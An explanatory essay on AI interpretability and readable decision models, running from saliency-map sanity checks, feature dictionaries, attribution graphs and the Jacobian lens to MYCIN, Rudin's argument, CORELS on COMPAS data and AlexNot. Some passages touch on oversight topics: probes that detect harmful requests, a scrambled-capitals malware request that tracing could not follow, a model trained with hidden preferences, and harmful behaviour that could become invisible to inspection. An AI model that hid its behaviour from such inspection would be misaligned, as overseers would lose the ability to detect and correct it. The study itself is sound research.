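This arithmetic is correct, but it could easily mislead the applicant. She might conclude from a share of 0.74 that paying off her debt would help, but the network would still refuse her without any debt. The shares also depend on whom she is compared with. Against someone with no missed payment and a debt of 40% of income, they are 1.34 and 0.90. Problems like these are one reason the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wants readable models for important decisions instead of explanations of unreadable ones.

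### Explanations that ignore the network

Anyone can check these explanations against the network's nine numbers. Explanations of large networks cannot be checked this way, and researchers often judged saliency maps by whether they looked sensible.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a better test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A map that explains what a network has learned should change if the network loses what it learned. They replaced an image network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and redrew the maps at each stage.

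Plain gradient maps changed, as they should, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network. But maps from Guided Backprop, which sets negative gradients to zero as it works back through the network, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. With integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, the outline of a bird was still visible after many layers had become random, but the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for or against the answer.

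Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on examples with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. The Guided Backprop maps still highlighted most of each handwritten digit. An edge detector, which outlines shapes without using any network, produced very similar pictures. Someone looking for a fault in the network would have learned nothing about it from such a map, however convincing it looked.

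Later work complicated these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP for deep networks, do respond to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the images. Guided Backprop passed the test when the pictures contained several objects, only one of which determined the right answer. The paper also points out that nobody knows what the "correct" map is.

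So a failure may partly reflect the choice of pictures, and a pass does not prove much, since a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran it on a new image model, found that the maps changed when the weights did, and took this as a sign that the maps show what the model uses. The test can rule out a bad map, but passing it is not enough to support that conclusion.

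### Dictionaries of features

Other researchers try to read the network itself. If it stores features as directions, they need to find those directions, and their main tool is the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, which they train on recordings of the first network's units. It rewrites each recording as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary:

recording ≈ strength 1 × direction 1 + strength 2 × direction 2 + …

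Training reduces the gap between the two sides. It also penalises large strengths so that most of them are zero for any given input. In the example with X and Y, most recordings lie along one of three directions, so a dictionary with those three directions could describe most applicants with a single strength, and a person could name each direction after a fact.

The autoencoder finds directions without naming them. A researcher or another language model reads the passages in which a direction is most active and proposes a label. By 2024, researchers had applied the method to networks with billions of weights and found directions for concepts as specific as the Golden Gate Bridge.

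The dictionaries have flaws. Barez and colleagues describe features that never become active, duplicate features, and features that change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. Dictionaries can also split a concept among features in unexpected ways. When Anthropic researchers tried twelve prompts that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during", they found no feature that was active for all twelve. A general feature can also fail to cover cases that more specific features represent. For example, a feature for American cities might exclude New York and Los Angeles because they have their own features.

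In March 2025 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that dictionary features did worse than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the network's units, at detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar kinds of prompts. The team then gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. But probes aren't a substitute for reading a network, because researchers have to decide in advance which concept a probe should look for, and a probe can pick up information that the network contains but doesn't use.

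### Tracing a single answer

Explaining a decision also requires knowing the connections between features. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced some of these connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a replacement model, in which 30 million dictionary features stand in for many of the original units. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, in which arrows between active features show how strongly each feature raises or lowers others.

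The graphs leave two things unexplained. Whatever the features cannot reproduce goes into "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. The replacement model also copies the original model's attention, the part of a language model that moves information between words, without explaining it.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The graph contained a route from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin, as well as a direct route from Dallas to Austin. Since the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues then experimented on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

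This is good evidence about one answer, but Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them "satisfying insight" for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and the published examples are only some of the successes. Reconstructing the original model's internal values from the features also left an average error of about 22%.

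Some of the failures would matter a great deal in a loan decision. One multiple-choice question was about when the Second World War ended, and 1945 was option B. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question, but it did not show how the model had chosen 1945, because that happened in the attention. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

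A replacement model can also produce the right output by the wrong steps. In toy circuits that researchers understand exactly, it can replace a chain of several steps with single-step shortcuts that give the same result. Training the model to use few features, which is meant to make it readable, can encourage these shortcuts. Experiments on the original network are therefore essential, though they become less reliable with distance, since the predicted effects of changing a feature are fairly accurate one layer later but much less accurate after many layers.

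### Words the model is ready to say

A newer method takes its labels from the language model's own vocabulary, so nobody has to train or label a dictionary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, calls it the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the lens estimates how a small change in the units would affect what the model says, either immediately or later in the text. It averages this effect over a thousand prompts to remove whatever is peculiar to one context. Apart from a rescaling step, the calculation is:

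J = average change in the final layer's values per unit change in this layer's values

word scores = output weights × J × this layer's values

The result is a ranked list of words that the units at that point generally make the model more likely to output. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it wrote down only the answer, 49, but the intermediate results 21 and 42 and then the answer reached the top of the list at successively later layers.

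Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether such hidden steps affect the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in the lists, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the spider direction with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The same kind of swap, tried on 50 questions that each had an unstated step, produced the intended new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

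Only around 25 of these word directions are active at a time, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the units' values, but they have a large effect on multi-step questions. For 90 such questions, the researchers used a different method to represent the hidden step, then split that representation into a part that matched the word directions and a much larger remainder. Swapping the matching part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. Swapping the remainder succeeded in only 6% when they also held the word directions fixed.

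Much of a model's other processing doesn't use the word directions. When asked to name an author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage, Sonnet 4.5 would normally name Gabriel García Márquez. After the researchers swapped the Spanish direction for the French one, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage under the same swap, it still wrote fluent Spanish. According to Anthropic's own summary, fluent speech, grammar and the recall of simple facts don't involve these directions. Gurnee and colleagues therefore warn that a harmful behaviour could become automatic through training and no longer be visible through the lens. Loan decisions could become hidden in the same way in a model that has refused thousands of similar applications.

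The lists can also be hard to interpret. They cover only concepts that the model's vocabulary can express as a single token, and some lists make no sense to the researchers. They leave out how the concepts relate to each other. A lender who saw "debt", "missed" and "refuse" in a list could not tell whether the debt had counted for or against the applicant.

### A language model against the five requirements

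The most detailed evidence on commercial language models comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku and the Claude 4.5 models, though Anthropic has since released newer ones. On that evidence, a leading language model would score as follows.

| Requirement | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Readable parts | partly | Researchers can name many features, but the names are approximate and much of the network has none |
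| Traceable steps | rarely | Even a good trace takes an expert hours and covers a single piece of the answer |
| Faithful explanation | for some answers | Experiments confirm that certain named steps affect the answer, but explanations leave out a great deal |
| Stated uncertainty | partly | The model's probabilities can be accurate, but they often concern words, not claims |
| Correctability | partly | Many changes to features work as intended, but many others fail |

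Current networks fall short on readable parts because a label that is right for one prompt can be too broad for another. One of the Texas features in the Dallas example responds to law and government in Texas. That detail didn't matter for the question about the capital, but someone who knew the feature only as "Texas" would mispredict when it activates on other prompts.

A computer could trace a language model's steps by logging every multiplication, but nobody could read the log in reasonable time. Attribution graphs are shorter. Lindsey and colleagues say that, when the method works, a trained person can often spot the main mechanism within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours. But each graph explains one piece of output, usually a word or part of a word, and a letter to a refused applicant would contain hundreds of these pieces. Much of the computation seems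 unnecessary for the most likely outputs, which may help. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found that a small part of a network, mostly in its early layers, can reproduce the top of the model's list of likely next words. But in a network with billions of weights, even a small part can still be far too large for a person to follow.

The strongest results for deep networks concern faithful explanation. In the Texas and spider swaps, changing what the explanation named changed the answer, which meets half of the test. The other half, that changing anything the explanation left out makes no difference, is much harder to pass. In the Dallas example, an explanation that mentioned only the route through Texas would fail it by omitting the shortcut. Whether the reasons a model writes for itself are faithful is a separate question.

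### How well networks know what they don't know

A network does not need readable parts to give useful probabilities. Researchers call the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies calibration.

Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that the deep image networks of the time were badly overconfident, but that a simple correction removed most of the problem. The correction divides the network's final scores by a single number, called the temperature, which researchers choose using examples held out of training. Suppose a network choosing between two answers gives its choices a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, but is right only 75% of the time. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, which lowers them to 3 to 1, or 75%, without changing which answer the network chooses.

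Language models can be well calibrated too. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options in multiple-choice questions closely matched how often they were correct, but that the match got worse after the training that turned it into an assistant. Uncertainty about a word also differs from uncertainty about a fact. A model might divide its probability between "refuse" and "decline" while being certain of the decision, or give "refuse" 99% probability because the earlier part of the letter it is writing leaves no other way to finish the sentence.

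Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that are active by default and make it reply that it cannot answer. Features for well-known people and things switch them off. This works when the model has learned both a name and the relevant facts, but it can fail when it has learned only the name. In one case the model named a paper by a real author without having learned the answer, apparently because the familiar name had suppressed the default features. Changing these features by hand can also make the model answer questions that it should decline. Networks therefore contain usable information about their own uncertainty, but a model's stated confidence still needs checking against its past accuracy on that kind of question.

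### Correcting a network through its features

The lender could not predict the side effects of changing a single weight in its network. Changing a feature is often more predictable, because researchers can use its label to predict the effect. The spider-type swaps produced the predicted answer in 70% of trials, which is impressive for a system that nobody designed to be edited this way, but they failed in the other 30%. In a broader test, researchers checked whether one swap, such as France for China, would correctly change the answers to several different questions. This succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap.

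One reason for the failures is that an answer can have several causes. Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of the model that other researchers had trained to have odd preferences, including adding chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". Suppressing the features for these trained preferences changed the answer to "vegetables". But those features had contributed only weakly to the original answer. Ordinary cooking features, such as herbs, had stronger direct connections to the word "chocolate", and these would remain after the correction, so an operator who tested only the soup question might think the fault was gone.

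Retraining can also change a model's internal processing, and researchers can use the lens to check what changed. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" began to appear in the lens's word lists. Removing the directions for 63 such words raised the trained model's score on a deception test from 0.05 to 0.23, where lower is better. This undid part of the improvement, so those directions were one of its causes. The rest came from changes that the researchers had not identified.

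## Decisions made by readable rules and programs

Programmers who write a decision procedure as explicit rules already know its parts, because they chose and named them. An early example is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford developed in the 1970s to help doctors identify the bacteria causing serious infections and choose antibiotics.

### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

MYCIN worked backwards from a question. To find out which organism was causing an infection, it checked the conditions of the rules that could identify the organism. Any condition it could not yet settle became a new question, which it tried to answer with other rules or by asking the doctor.

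MYCIN's Rule 9, for example, identifies an organism as Neisseria, with a certainty of 0.8, if it is spherical and gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test). In the program this rule is a few lines of code, but programmers built all the rules from 60 basic expressions and gave each expression an English template, so MYCIN could print any rule as a readable sentence.

Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce part of a consultation. MYCIN's fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the doctor typed WHY, and MYCIN printed rule 37, the rule it was trying to apply. Three of the rule's conditions already held, since the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient had also caught it outside hospital, there was evidence of 0.8 that it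 belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family that includes many gut bacteria. The doctor typed WHY again, and MYCIN printed rule 3, which uses the family to work out the exact organism. The chain was:

caught in hospital? → rule 37 → which family? → rule 3 → which organism?

The HOW command worked in the other direction, tracing a conclusion back to its evidence. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had established that the organism could grow with or without oxygen, it cited rule 27. When the doctor asked the same about the staining result, it displayed "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

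These explanations were faithful because MYCIN took them from a record of its own computation. During a consultation, it logged every goal, the rules it tried for that goal, and why any of those rules failed. The log was a tree, in which WHY moved up a level and HOW moved down. A doctor who disagreed with a conclusion could find the rule responsible. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* describes a separate program that experts could then use to change the rule.

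### What the rules left out

William Clancey, one of MYCIN's developers, also worked on GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, he reports that MYCIN's explanations were of surprisingly little use to a student. If the rules held the experts' knowledge, students should have been able to learn from them.

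One MYCIN rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN did not include this reason. A student who asked WHY would see only the rule and the goal it served. The omission could also matter to doctors, who might well accept stained teeth if a child had a life-threatening infection and no other drug would work. But nothing in the rule distinguishes it from one that prevents a fatal reaction.

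The purpose of some conditions was also easy to misread. One rule applied to patients who were over 17 and alcoholic. Clancey explains that the age condition was there only to screen out children, whom the rule's author assumed not to be alcoholics. Someone could understand every word of the rule, mistake age for part of the medical evidence, and wrongly change the limit on that basis.

The order of MYCIN's questions was even harder to explain. Within a rule, the order of the conditions reflected an expert's strategy, such as establishing that the patient had meningitis before asking whether bacteria had caused it, but MYCIN did not record that strategy. It tried the rules in numerical order, the order in which people had entered them. So it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroid rule was number 543.

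The certainty figures had a similar problem. Clancey found that the figures in rules about causes generally mixed how likely a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider when choosing treatment, even though a figure such as 0.8 looks like a probability. An organism could score higher because it would be dangerous to miss. Nobody can check such a figure against a record of past patients, so it fails the requirement of stated uncertainty. The lender's probabilistic model avoids this by keeping the 31% risk of default separate from the cost of a default.

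Clancey wrote a program to supply some of the missing reasons for 40 of the meningitis rules. It related each rule to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For a rule linking alcoholism to one type of meningitis, its explanation was that alcoholics can breathe organisms from the mouth and throat into their lungs, and that they have less resistance to infection. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) built a prototype for a similar purpose, which used causal reasoning and adjusted its explanations to the user.

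Clancey did not conclude that every reason belongs in the rules. Doctors often can't say why a rule they follow is correct, and they work faster by skipping steps that are the same for every patient. Explanations also have no natural stopping point. Which explanation satisfies a reader depends on what they already know, and a full account of the tetracycline rule soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. This is a practical difficulty for Lenat and Marcus, who want each "why is that?" answered down to first principles or given facts.

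### Names and what they refer to

People who read a rule also bring their own knowledge to its words. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned that this can make programs look cleverer than they are. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his complaint about "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes the code does. A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND may mislead many people, including himself. McDermott advised calling it G0034 and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

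McDermott proposed the same test for stored facts. A program of the kind he criticised might contain the statement that happiness is a state of mind. Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* recounts his suggestion to rename "state of mind" to G1073, which makes the statement look much less impressive. Nothing else in the program connects the term to minds or to happiness.

The lender's rule passes this test. If the lender renames "missed payment" to G1, the program makes the same decisions, and anyone can work out what G1 means by tracing it to the bank's payment records. But if a different rule uses a quantity called "good character", which the program calculates from the applicant's postcode, removing the name leaves only a postcode. Readable parts therefore need meanings that people can check, not just familiar names. The labels that researchers give to features in deep networks need the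 same check, since the "Texas" feature, for example, responds to law and government.

Clancey later applied a similar criticism to his own work. In 1975 he had labelled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". More than a decade later, he thought a better title would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know."

### Rudin's argument for readable models

People wrote MYCIN's rules by hand, but programs can also learn readable rules from data. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that they should do so wherever a decision can seriously affect someone's life. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

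- Any post-hoc explanation of a black box is wrong somewhere.
- When the stakes are high, relying on a black box and a faulty explanation of it can do serious harm.
- Readable models are often as accurate as black boxes, at least when the data consists of meaningful facts.
- So people should use readable models for these decisions, and stop trying to explain black boxes.

Rudin argues that explanations of a black box must be wrong, because a perfect one would make the black box unnecessary. If a simple model correctly explained every decision, a lender could use it instead. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and the lender may not know which person.

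Even complete agreement between an imitation and the original model would not be enough, because two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are both correlated with race in the data, so an imitation of COMPAS could rely on race even if the original does not.

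This shows that an explanation can be unfaithful, but "must be wrong" is too strong. Rudin has in mind a second model that stands in for the whole of the first. An explanation of a single decision doesn't have to do that and can be true, like the lender's statement that the applicant would have got her loan without the missed payment.

Rudin doubts that it is enough to tell people what change would have altered a model's output, partly because they need to combine that output with facts the model lacks. COMPAS, for example, ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and judges are supposed to allow for that themselves. A judge who can see the model knows about this omission, but a judge who is only told that one fewer prior arrest would have lowered the score does not. Rudin thus shows that explanations of black boxes leave things out, sometimes including what the user most needs.

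The evidence of harm is more mixed. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information, and Rudin notes that if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error. For exactly 130 entries the share is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%, compared with 3% for three entries. But this is an argument for models with few inputs, since a readable model with 130 inputs would suffer from the same typing errors, although a defendant might find them easier to spot.

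During the California wildfires of 2018, a private company's model rated the air as good while other models rated it dangerous. Nobody outside the company could find out why. The obstacle was secrecy, and Rudin acknowledges that COMPAS would also be readable if its owner published it. A law requiring disclosure might solve such problems without changing the model. Rudin also describes a neural network for X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which indicated the type of machine that took it. Rudin writes that an interpretable model would have revealed the mistake, and so would "even an explainable model". Rudin thus concedes that post-hoc explanations can at least help developers find faults.

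Rudin proposes two policies. The stricter one forbids a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. The weaker one only requires sellers of black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Its advantage is that it makes sellers measure the trade-off between accuracy and readability instead of assuming the result.

### Three rules against COMPAS

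Rudin and several colleagues looked for a readable replacement for COMPAS using public records from Broward County, Florida. The result was this list for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
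- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS, short for Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists, found this list by searching for the lowest value of:

cost = share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ is the smallest reduction in error that justifies adding another rule. If λ is 0.01, a fourth rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

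There are far too many possible lists to try one by one, so CORELS searches for groups of lists that it can safely discard. The rules apply in order, so once an early rule applies to a person, no later rule can change the prediction. Suppose the first two rules of an unfinished list already misclassify 20% of all cases. With λ at 0.01, every list that begins with those two rules must have an objective value of at least 0.20 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.22. If CORELS has already found a complete list with a lower value, such as 0.21, it can discard all of those lists without evaluating each one.

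In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) explain that CORELS continues until it has examined or ruled out every list. It can then certify that no other list built from the same conditions has a lower objective value on the training data. According to Rudin, this took less than a minute for the Florida records.

Angelino and colleagues measured accuracy by repeatedly training on nine-tenths of the data and testing on the rest. The rule lists were right in 66.5% of cases and COMPAS in 66.0%. The standard deviation between tests was 1.8 percentage points for the rule lists and 1.9 for COMPAS, so the half-point gap is not evidence that either is better. Methods such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, did no better than the rule lists.

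In this case, the court gained no measurable accuracy from a secret model with more than 130 inputs. But both models make wrong predictions for one person in three, which is a poor basis for keeping someone in jail. They may have tied because the records contain little information about who will be arrested, and one county's records are not enough to show that readable models do as well on richer data. The comparison also scored only yes-or-no predictions, while COMPAS produces graded risk scores, so a court that uses the grades would lose that detail by switching to the list.

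The list doesn't remove the racial disparity either. Angelino and colleagues found that both models had higher false positive rates for Black people, meaning that they wrongly predicted rearrest for a larger share of the Black defendants who were not arrested again. Since the list does not mention race, the disparity must come from the facts it does use, and anyone can start looking for the source in the prior offences.

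A reader can spot other faults in the list within a minute. It predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences but not for a 19-year-old woman with three. If a court considers that unacceptable, it can correct the list in a way that the lender could not correct its network. It can remove sex from the first rule and work out that only the predictions for women aged 18 to 20 with three or fewer prior offences will change.

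Like MYCIN's rules, the list leaves out the reasons behind it, such as why a 20-year-old man should be a greater risk than a 21-year-old one. Angelino and colleagues warn that their models only predict and "cannot be used for policy-making", because they do not represent causes or the consequences of different mistakes. The list also has no measure of uncertainty.

Rudin describes another kind of readable model that does. Another learning program, RiskSLIM, produced a short points table for arrests within three years of release. Someone released at 18 to 24 gets one point and someone released at 40 or over loses one, and prior arrests add up to three more. The table converts the total into a risk:

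| Total points | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A person with no prior arrests has a stated risk of 50.0% if released at 20 and 11.9% if released at 45. A court can compare these figures with what later happens to the people it releases.

### Accuracy on tables of data

Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerns tabular data, which has one row for each person or case and one column for each named fact. On such data, Rudin writes, complex models often do no better than simple ones once the columns are well prepared. In a project Rudin worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. The bigger improvements came from reading the models, noticing faults in the data and preparing it again.

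The simplest models do less well in broader tests. For years, boosted trees usually performed best on tabular data. They add together the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to reduce the errors left by the ones before it. A person can read any one of the trees but not the sum of several hundred. A newer alternative is a network pretrained on millions of artificial tables. Given a lender's table of past loans, such a network can make predictions for new applicants without further training. In January 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that their network, TabPFN, had outperformed tuned boosted trees on tables of up to 10,000 rows.

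TabArena, a benchmark of 51 tabular datasets that other researchers published later in 2025, found that pretrained networks were best on small datasets and that boosted trees remained strong. Linear models ranked near the bottom. The explainable boosting machine, which adds up a readable curve for each input and terms for some pairs of inputs, ranked between the linear models and the boosted trees.

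These averages over many datasets are compatible with Rudin's claim that a good readable model often exists for a particular problem if someone makes the effort to find it. A lender with a few well-understood columns may lose nothing by choosing a points table, but to find out, it has to train a boosted tree or a pretrained network on the same records and compare the results. Rudin's weaker policy would require sellers to make this comparison.

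### AlexNot's search for short programs

Rule lists only combine conditions on columns that someone has prepared. Readable programs can do much more, because they can transform their input in several steps. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present AlexNot (2026), a system that writes such programs for itself without a neural network.

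They tested it on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so programmers can't write the rules in advance, and there are too few examples to train a deep network in the usual way. When ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025, at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts, while language models without extra reasoning steps scored 0%, according to Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test (quoted in Willison, 2025).

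AlexNot searches for the program that best compresses the examples, so it favours short programs that make few errors. Suppose a puzzle uses grids of 100 cells with ten possible colours, and each "after" grid is the mirror image of its "before" grid. If there are 32 possible instructions, choosing one takes 5 bits, since 2⁵ is 32. Correcting a wrong cell takes about 10 bits, roughly 6.6 to identify the cell and 3.3 to give its colour.

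| Program | Bits for the program | Wrong cells | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the grid | 5 | 12 | about 125 |
| Mirror the grid | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Mirror the grid, then paint the top-left corner red | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The program that paints the corner also fits the examples, because the corner happens to be red in all of them. On a new grid it may give a different answer. In the standard version of this method, each extra bit halves a program's probability, so the longer program is 32 times less likely than the plain mirror. If these are the only two candidates, the mirror has a probability of about 97%. AlexNot also returns a range of possible answers with approximate probabilities, which need the same check as the lender's 31%.

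Trying every program would take too long, since 32 instructions already allow more than 33 million five-step programs. AlexNot uses an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies candidate programs and keeps the better ones. It also has pattern-matchers that suggest promising steps. The pattern-matchers cover concepts that nearly everyone shares, such as movement, counting, and whether two things are the same.

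The result is code that a person can read and run. If AlexNot solves a puzzle for the wrong reason, as the corner-painting program would, a reader can see the unnecessary step in the code. McDermott might have objected to the paper's title, which equates understanding with compression and intuition with pattern-matching, but the system would score the same if its parts had meaningless names.

### How AlexNot compares

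AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles, taking 30 seconds of processor time and costing $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger also combined it with NVARC, a neural system that ARC Prize names as the top scorer in its 2025 competition. The combined system scored 31.53% on the leaderboard of Kaggle, the website that hosts the competition.

| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
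| AlexNot | 13.33% | public set |
| NVARC | 24% | private set |
| AlexNot with NVARC | 31.53% | Kaggle leaderboard |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | ARC Prize's own testing |

The 24% comes from *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), and ARC Prize reported the score for OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. In *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026), the AI company Imbue claims an even higher score, 95%, for a method in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro writes and revises code. It reports 34% for the same method with freely downloadable models.

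The rows of the table are not directly comparable. AlexNot's 13.33% may be inflated because developers can study the public puzzles while building a system, but cannot see the private ones. The budgets also differ greatly. Case and Danger estimate that AlexNot is over 5,000 times cheaper than the leading entries of 2025, which implies that those entries cost about 18 cents a puzzle. Competition entries have to run on limited hardware, while the companies behind commercial models spend enormous sums on training beforehand.

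Still, these differences cannot fully explain a gap between 13% and more than 90%. Knoop and Chollet wrote in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (October 2024) that deep learning was "not enough" to win the prize and would have to be combined with a search for programs. Imbue's method combines the two, but AlexNot shows how far the search gets alone.

AlexNot compares better with other small systems. ARC Prize lists two small neural systems from 2025. The Tiny Recursive Model scores about 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and CompressARC, which like AlexNot works by compression, scores about 4%. Case and Danger describe their system as a proof of concept and say they do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

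They take the combined system's score of 31.53% as evidence that neural and symbolic methods work better together. That seems likely, since the score is higher than either system's own, but the scores come from different puzzles and the size of the gain is uncertain. The combined system is also less transparent than AlexNot. If AlexNot solves about 13% of the leaderboard puzzles, as it does of the public ones, more than half of the combined system's correct answers must come from NVARC, which does not produce a readable program.

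### Where readable code stops

AlexNot and the other readable systems start with facts that someone has already extracted. An ARC puzzle arrives as a grid of numbers, so AlexNot never has to find the squares in a photograph. MYCIN could explain its conclusions back to the staining result, but the explanation ended there with "You said so", because a person had looked through the microscope. Mitchell notes that most work on symbolic AI has dealt with reasoning about input that something else has already perceived. If a lender uses a deep network to read scanned payslips and a simple rule to decide on the loan, the rule is still readable, but if an applicant is refused because the network misread a payslip, nobody can trace the reason.

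Readable systems have also tended to be narrow. Mitchell describes how the expert systems of the 1980s failed in unfamiliar situations because the experts who wrote the rules relied on common sense they had never written down. Deep networks can fail in such situations too, as Mitchell points out, but current language models cover far more subjects than any set of rules. Case and Danger tried to show that their approach generalises by building a second version, AlexNot-ODE, which rediscovers known equations in physics, the life sciences and business from small amounts of noisy data. This extends the approach beyond coloured grids, though equations need different building blocks.

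People have to choose those building blocks, such as MYCIN's 60 expressions, the categories of age and offence that CORELS needs, and AlexNot's pattern-matchers. The choice is unusually easy for ARC-AGI-2 because its designers restricted the puzzles to concepts that nearly everyone shares, so a programmer knows roughly which ones to supply. Nobody has drawn up a comparable list of the reasons people fail to repay loans. A rule can take account of a sick parent or a factory closure only if somebody has included that information as a column in the table.

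## Active inference and the case for explicit models

A probabilistic model, unlike a rule, can sometimes infer and use a fact that nobody has recorded. If a lender lists "illness in the family" as a possible cause of missed payments and states how often it leads to them, the model can estimate the probability of illness from the applicant's payments alone. A program could also work out whether asking the applicant for another document would be worth the delay. Active inference is a method for doing both. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed it as a theory of how brains perceive and act, and some researchers and companies now build software with it.

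Researchers call a program that uses active inference an agent. Its "beliefs" are the probabilities it stores, so the word does not imply that the program has a mind.

### Four tables for a small maze

An agent starts at the centre of a small maze. The left and right arms are equally likely to hold a reward, and the other arm holds a loss. A third location has a cue, an arrow pointing to the reward. The agent has two moves, but if it enters an arm on the first, it stays there and gets the same outcome at both steps.

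The position of the reward is a hidden state, a fact that affects what happens but that the agent can't see directly. The agent gets only observations, such as the arrow or the reward itself, and has to infer the hidden state from them. Van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, work through a similar maze, which is a standard example in this field. The designer describes the maze in four tables:

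| Table | What it states | In the maze |
|---|---|---|
| A | What each hidden state makes the agent observe | In the left arm, the agent sees the reward if the reward is on the left, and the loss if it isn't |
| B | How each action changes the hidden state | "Go left" moves the agent to the left arm, and no action moves the reward |
| C | Which observations the agent prefers | Reward 0.80, neutral 0.15, loss 0.05 |
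| D | What the agent believes at the start | The reward is on the left with probability 50% |

Tables A, B and D make up a generative model, like the lender's model of default. Table C expresses a goal. Its 0.80 is easy to mistake for a forecast, but an agent that guesses an arm finds the reward only half the time. Writing goals as probabilities lets the agent combine them with its beliefs in a single score.

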